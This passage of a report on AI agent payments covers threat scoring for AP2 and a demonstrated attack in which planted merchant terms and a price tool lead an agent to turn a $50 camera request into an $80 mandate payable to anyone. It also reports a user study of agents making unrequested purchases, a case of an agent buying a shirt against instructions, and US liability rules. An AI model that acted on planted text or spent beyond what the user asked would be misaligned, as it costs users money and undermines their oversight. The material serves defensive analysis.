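| The state of the transaction, such as whether someone has already used a mandate | 9 |
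| The records needed to settle a dispute | 7 |

They scored each threat separately for five ways of deploying AP2. The score averages two figures out of ten, one for the severity of the attack and one for how much the agent's features make it worse. They then multiply the average by 0.97 because the attacks were demonstrations, not known crimes. Planted text that influences a mandate before signing scores

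(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

Eight threats scored in the high range (7.0 to 8.9) in at least one type of deployment. Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity band. This suggests that the scores are consistent, but not that they predict how often thieves will use each attack.

Five demonstrations covered all eight high-rated threats. One shows how a user can approve more than they meant to:

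1. A user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50.
2. A second agent is supposed to flag any request for broader authority. A recent change to its instructions lets it accept exceptions that seem justified.
3. The merchant's terms state that the purchase may need authority for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
4. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent turns this into a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
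5. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the rest as flexibility for checkout. The user approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

The $80 charge is within the signed limit, so a policy engine that checks only the mandate will allow it. Aviv and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to compare the mandate with the user's original limit before the user signs.

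The researchers built their own AP2 deployment because no complete public one existed at the time. Live services may have protections or weaknesses that it did not have.

### What the person approving must see

When an unwanted payment passes every check, the remaining defence is to ask the user, and whether that helps depends on what the screen shows. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers are wary of letting an agent make the final decision anyway.

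For a finished purchase, the shopper needs to see the product, quantity, total and payee. For authority that the agent will use later, Aviv and colleagues would also show the exact maximum amount and a plain warning if the agent can pay anyone. The camera buyer should have seen "up to $80, to any seller".

To notice the selection attack, the shopper needs to see that a $60 pair matches the request. Even a complete description of the $95 shoes would not show this. Software should generate the comparison from the shop's listings, because the agent might repeat the false claim if it wrote the comparison itself. The shopper can then ask the shop whether the cheaper pair is really unavailable.

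A compromised device can undermine the user's approval. Aviv and colleagues describe a device that shows one set of terms while signing another, and a decoy window that captures the user's approval for a mandate they never saw. Approval on a separate phone is safer, but only if the phone builds its display from the exact data it signs.

### What people approve when an agent asks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well ordinary users supervise an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, watched an agent carry out 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

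One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on actions that a model had not already allowed. A third set rules in advance for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
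| Insurance approved when the agent asked | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Lounge pass approved when the agent asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |

Users who wrote rules were the least protected because they seldom wrote firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

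Approval rates may differ partly because people who chose "never" for spending did not see the lounge pass, so the remaining group was probably more willing to buy it. That cannot explain the whole result, since the share of unrequested actions that went ahead includes everyone. Yan also added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, and nobody was spending their own money. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group did reliably worse than the group that approved everything, but not reliably worse than the group with a model reviewer.

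The people who faced the most approval requests approved the fewest actions they had not asked for, so cutting the number of requests does not automatically make people more careful. But the study took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens after weeks of use.

Evidence from longer use is less encouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. These findings fit Anthropic's test, in which people stopped few of the dangerous commands they saw.

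A-VIP's protection against the selection attack also depends on whether shoppers reject a steered purchase when asked to confirm it. If they approved such purchases as often as Yan's participants approved the lounge pass, confirmation would stop between about 39% and 68% of these attacks. The true figure could be lower, because nobody had requested the lounge pass, whereas the shopper offered the $95 shoes did ask for shoes.

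Software can add information to each approval request to help the user decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can undo an action, which for a purchase could mean marking it "final sale" or "free returns". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that links a new request to earlier actions and shows their combined effect. A tenant about to approve a second rent payment would see the first one beside it.

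### Who bears the loss

If the user approves the purchase, or the agent makes it within its limits, who bears the loss depends on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. In the United States, this varies by payment method.

| Method | Test for authorisation | Who is likely to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card or bank transfer | The consumer gave the agent the credentials | The consumer |
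| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The merchant if a dispute over the goods succeeds, otherwise the consumer |
| Business payment order or wire transfer | The bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith | The customer who holds the account |
| Stablecoin payment through x402 | No standard right to reverse the payment | The payer |

#### Debit cards and bank transfers

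Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended.

FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of a consumer whose agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer authorised the agent's access and so may have no right to dispute the purchase as unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the legal caps on a consumer's losses at typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, but these apply only to unauthorised transactions and so would not help here.

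Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could be left paying for AI agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes them responsible for certain errors, including incorrect transfers. A Consumer Bankers Association paper describes the application of existing consumer protection rules to agent payments as uncertain.

Some companies that supply agents might also have duties under Regulation E. According to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the regulation covers any company that issues a means of access to an account and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers.

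#### Credit cards

Credit cards give the consumer another way to recover the money. Even if the payment was authorised, the consumer can dispute the charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. According to Goodwin's analysis, which Mondaq also published, the merchant bears the loss in practice if the dispute succeeds.

This rule could discourage a shop from steering agents towards expensive products. But the $95 shoes would arrive exactly as ordered, so the shopper would probably have to refuse them to have a case. The rule also exposes honest merchants to claims from customers who regret what their agent chose.

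The credit card test for authority has not yet been tried on AI agents. As of November 2026, Chargeflow, a company that publishes guidance on payment disputes, had found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the consumer finance regulator.

#### Business payments and stablecoins

Businesses have less protection. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody authorised it. A compromised agent that passes the procedure can therefore leave the company with the loss.

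An x402 payment settles immediately, and the payer has no standard right to reverse it. FBT Gibbons says some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transactions, but usually only when a court or the authorities request it. The signed limits are especially important because the payer has little chance of recovering the money.

#### Card network rules

Visa's public rules now cover purchases by agents, under a new framework dated 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin explains that companies offering agent payments must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that reflect those instructions and keep records. Mastercard has programmes for agent payments, but its public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons examined them.

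A company that follows the network's rules may avoid the network's penalties, but a customer can still sue it. Goodwin regards the dispute between the user and the agent provider as the main unsettled question. For example, an agent might book a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that any traveller would want a connection they can make, and the provider could reply that the user never asked for more time. Courts would have to decide such cases on their facts.

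#### Proving what the user wanted

Those facts may be hard to establish. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, expect payment disputes to depend increasingly on whether anyone can prove what the user told the agent to do.

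Signed mandates provide some of this evidence, but they can also count against the user. If the camera buyer disputes the $80 charge, the merchant can produce a valid mandate for up to $80. The buyer would need a record of the original $50 request and of what the approval screen showed.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the user's instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require the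 retailer, agent provider and payment service to link their records.
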